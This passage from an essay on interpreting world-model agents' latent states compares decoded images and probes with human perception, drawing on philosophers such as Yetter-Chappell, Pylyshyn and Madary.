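In the earlier example, a shadow under the left door raised an agent's belief in "left" from 0.7 to 0.91. A second agent, trained in rooms where the ball was usually on the right, might start at 0.2, and the same shadow would raise its belief only to 0.53. Both agents interpret the image by the same rule, but their different starting probabilities leave one nearly certain and the other undecided. Neither belief is a perceptual failure if each agent's starting probability was right for the rooms where it learned.

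If the brain works with probabilities, why doesn't the world look probabilistic? The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that how the world appears to us is disconnected from how the brain encodes it. Madary (2012), in *How Would the World Look if It Looked as if It were...*, argues that this answer misses a possible advantage of the probabilistic approach.

A similar gap exists in an RSSM, where it is easier to examine. An image decoded from a single sample from the prior can look as definite as an ordinary room looks to a person, even when the prior is uncertain.

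### Does a decoder force a picture onto the state?

A legend solves the problem only if the state contains something for each part of the picture to refer to. Yetter-Chappell's *Low-Res Consciousness* gives a simple example of content that doesn't meet this condition.

The thought "a man walks into a bar" doesn't specify how tall the man is or what he is wearing, but a picture of the event has to show a figure of some height, with some clothes or none.

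A latent state can record roughly where an object is without recording its exact position, and an image decoded from that state can be misleading even if the decoder works perfectly. Suppose an agent's state records only that a 2-by-2 ball is somewhere in the right half of a 64-by-64 image. A squared-error decoder averages over the 1,953 positions where the ball fits in that half, giving each pixel there a brightness of about 0.2%, or roughly half a grey level in an ordinary image file. The viewer sees no ball and may conclude that the agent has lost it. A diffusion decoder instead draws a sharp ball in one exact place, which adds about 11 bits of information about the position that the state doesn't contain.

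A blurred picture is still specific at every point, so it doesn't leave details out the way a sentence can. Yetter-Chappell discusses a row of letters on an optometrist's chart that a patient sees only as a blur. The patient can't tell where the strokes of the letters are, but a printer could reproduce the blurred row exactly, dot by dot, so only its interpretation is open. Likewise, a blurred decoded image has a definite value for every pixel, even if the state it was decoded from has no definite value for most of them.

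Calì summarises a related objection from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. An inner picture wouldn't help a robot cross a room full of furniture, because something would then have to look at the picture and interpret it. Lists of properties don't help much either, since the robot needs to deal with a particular chair, not chairs in general. Pylyshyn proposed that visual representations contain pointers, which pick out objects directly by their place in the surroundings and connect them to possible movements.

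The argument about an inner viewer doesn't count against decoders as a tool for people, because the image is for the person who runs the decoder, and the agent doesn't need it. But pointers would be a problem, because the image would omit the fact that matters most for the agent's next action. For example, a robot's state might mark the middle of three identical cups on a table as the one to pick up. The decoded image shows the three cups but not the mark. If someone edits the state to mark the left cup, the robot reaches for that cup instead, but the image stays the same.

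Philosophers also dispute whether human perception is picture-like, so an image may not be the right form for comparing an agent with a person. *What Is It Like to Be in a Pure Perceptual State?* examines the idea that people have purely perceptual states, meaning states that are non-conceptual, have the format of an image and feel distinctive. It argues that one can't test this idea empirically and that it is most likely unfounded.

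The objection is therefore sound as a warning about reading single images, but it doesn't show that the content is out of reach. Other ways of decoding the same state can recover what an image hides:

| What the state contains | One decoded image | A better way to read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ball is in the right half | No visible ball, or a ball in an arbitrary place | A probe that answers "left" or "right" |
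| The ball is behind one of two doors | Two faint balls, or one sharp ball | Many samples, with a count for each door |
| A building is behind the agent | Nothing, because the camera faces forward | A map decoded from the state |
| The middle cup is the target | Three identical cups | A probe for the target, or an edit that changes it |

The output formats of these methods can add detail that the agent's state lacks. A probe that must answer "left" or "right" will do so even if the state contains no information about the ball, and a map must place a building at some point on a grid even if the state records only that the agent passed one. Comparing a probe's accuracy with the base rate shows whether its answers come from the state. If the ball is on the right in 60% of episodes, a probe can reach 60% accuracy by always answering "right", without using the state.

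Decoding the state into several formats also helps, because disagreements between them can reveal things that one method alone would miss. If the probe reliably finds the ball in the right half but the decoded image is empty, the state contains coarse information that the image can't show. If the image shows a sharp ball in one place but a probe trained on exact positions spreads its probability over the whole right half, the exact place probably came from the decoder.

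### What people leave out and fill in

People don't take in the full camera frame either, so not every difference between an agent's state and the frame is a departure from human perception. Yetter-Chappell gives the example of a lavender water bottle at the edge of the visual field. It looks light, coloured and definitely not red, but it doesn't seem to have any particular colour. The retina has far fewer colour-sensitive cells away from its centre, and the visual cortex devotes less space to the periphery and averages more of what arrives from there. Yetter-Chappell concludes that the experience itself does not specify a shade, and that people overlook this because any object they turn to check appears in full colour.

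People can also perceive shape and timing imprecisely. When an angle rotates 2.5 times per second, people can tell it from an angle that differs by 40 degrees only 75% of the time. When two sounds are about 2 to 20 milliseconds apart, listeners hear two sounds but can't tell which came first. Someone who draws the rotating angle has to choose an exact angle, and someone who plays back the sounds has to choose an order, just as a decoder has to choose a brightness for each pixel.

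People also fill in what they don't receive. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. With one eye closed, people get no information from that part of the scene, but they don't notice a hole. A person looking at a tomato takes it to have a back, although only the front is visible. A decoder does something similar when it adds a kettle to a kitchen that the agent represents only vaguely, but the kettle appears in an image for somebody else and may be absent from the state the agent acts on.

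Yetter-Chappell's main argument is that if human experience can leave out an exact shade, there is no principled limit to how much another being's experience could leave out. It might present a triangle without any particular proportions. Sparse *representations* are easy to build in AI systems. A vector can record that an object is red and round without recording its texture, or that it is in the right half of a scene without recording exactly where. Yetter-Chappell treats whether an AI could have sparse *experiences* as a further question. Only the representations matter for interpreting a decoder, and it is ordinary for them to leave out an object's exact position.

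A clearer difference between people and these agents is what determines which things they perceive in detail. A person who needs to know the colour of the bottle looks at it, which brings it into the sharp centre of the visual field. The Aibo robot could do this to some extent by moving its head. An agent that receives a fixed 64-by-64 image has the same resolution everywhere. Under a pixel loss, an object's share of the training signal depends mostly on its size and contrast. If the image is too coarse to show a detail, the agent can only move nearer, if its task allows that.

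People also fill in missing detail when they look at decoded images. If a decoded image shows a grey smear next to a robot's gripper, someone who has just seen the camera frame will probably recognise the smear as a cup, while someone who hasn't may not. Printing the two images side by side therefore makes the decoded one look more informative than it is. Researchers could instead show the decoded images to people who don't know the scene, ask them to name and locate the objects, and count how often they are right.

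The same method could measure how much an agent's perceptual content differs from a person's. Participants would watch the frames that the encoder received, at the same size and speed, so that both had the same evidence. They would then answer the questions that a probe answers from the latent state, such as where the ball is or which door is open. The comparison would need to include which questions each gets wrong, because a person and a probe could both be right 80% of the time and fail on entirely different things. If the agent's errors were mostly about small objects and the participants' errors were mostly about objects far from where they were looking, this would show that both leave things out, but for different reasons.
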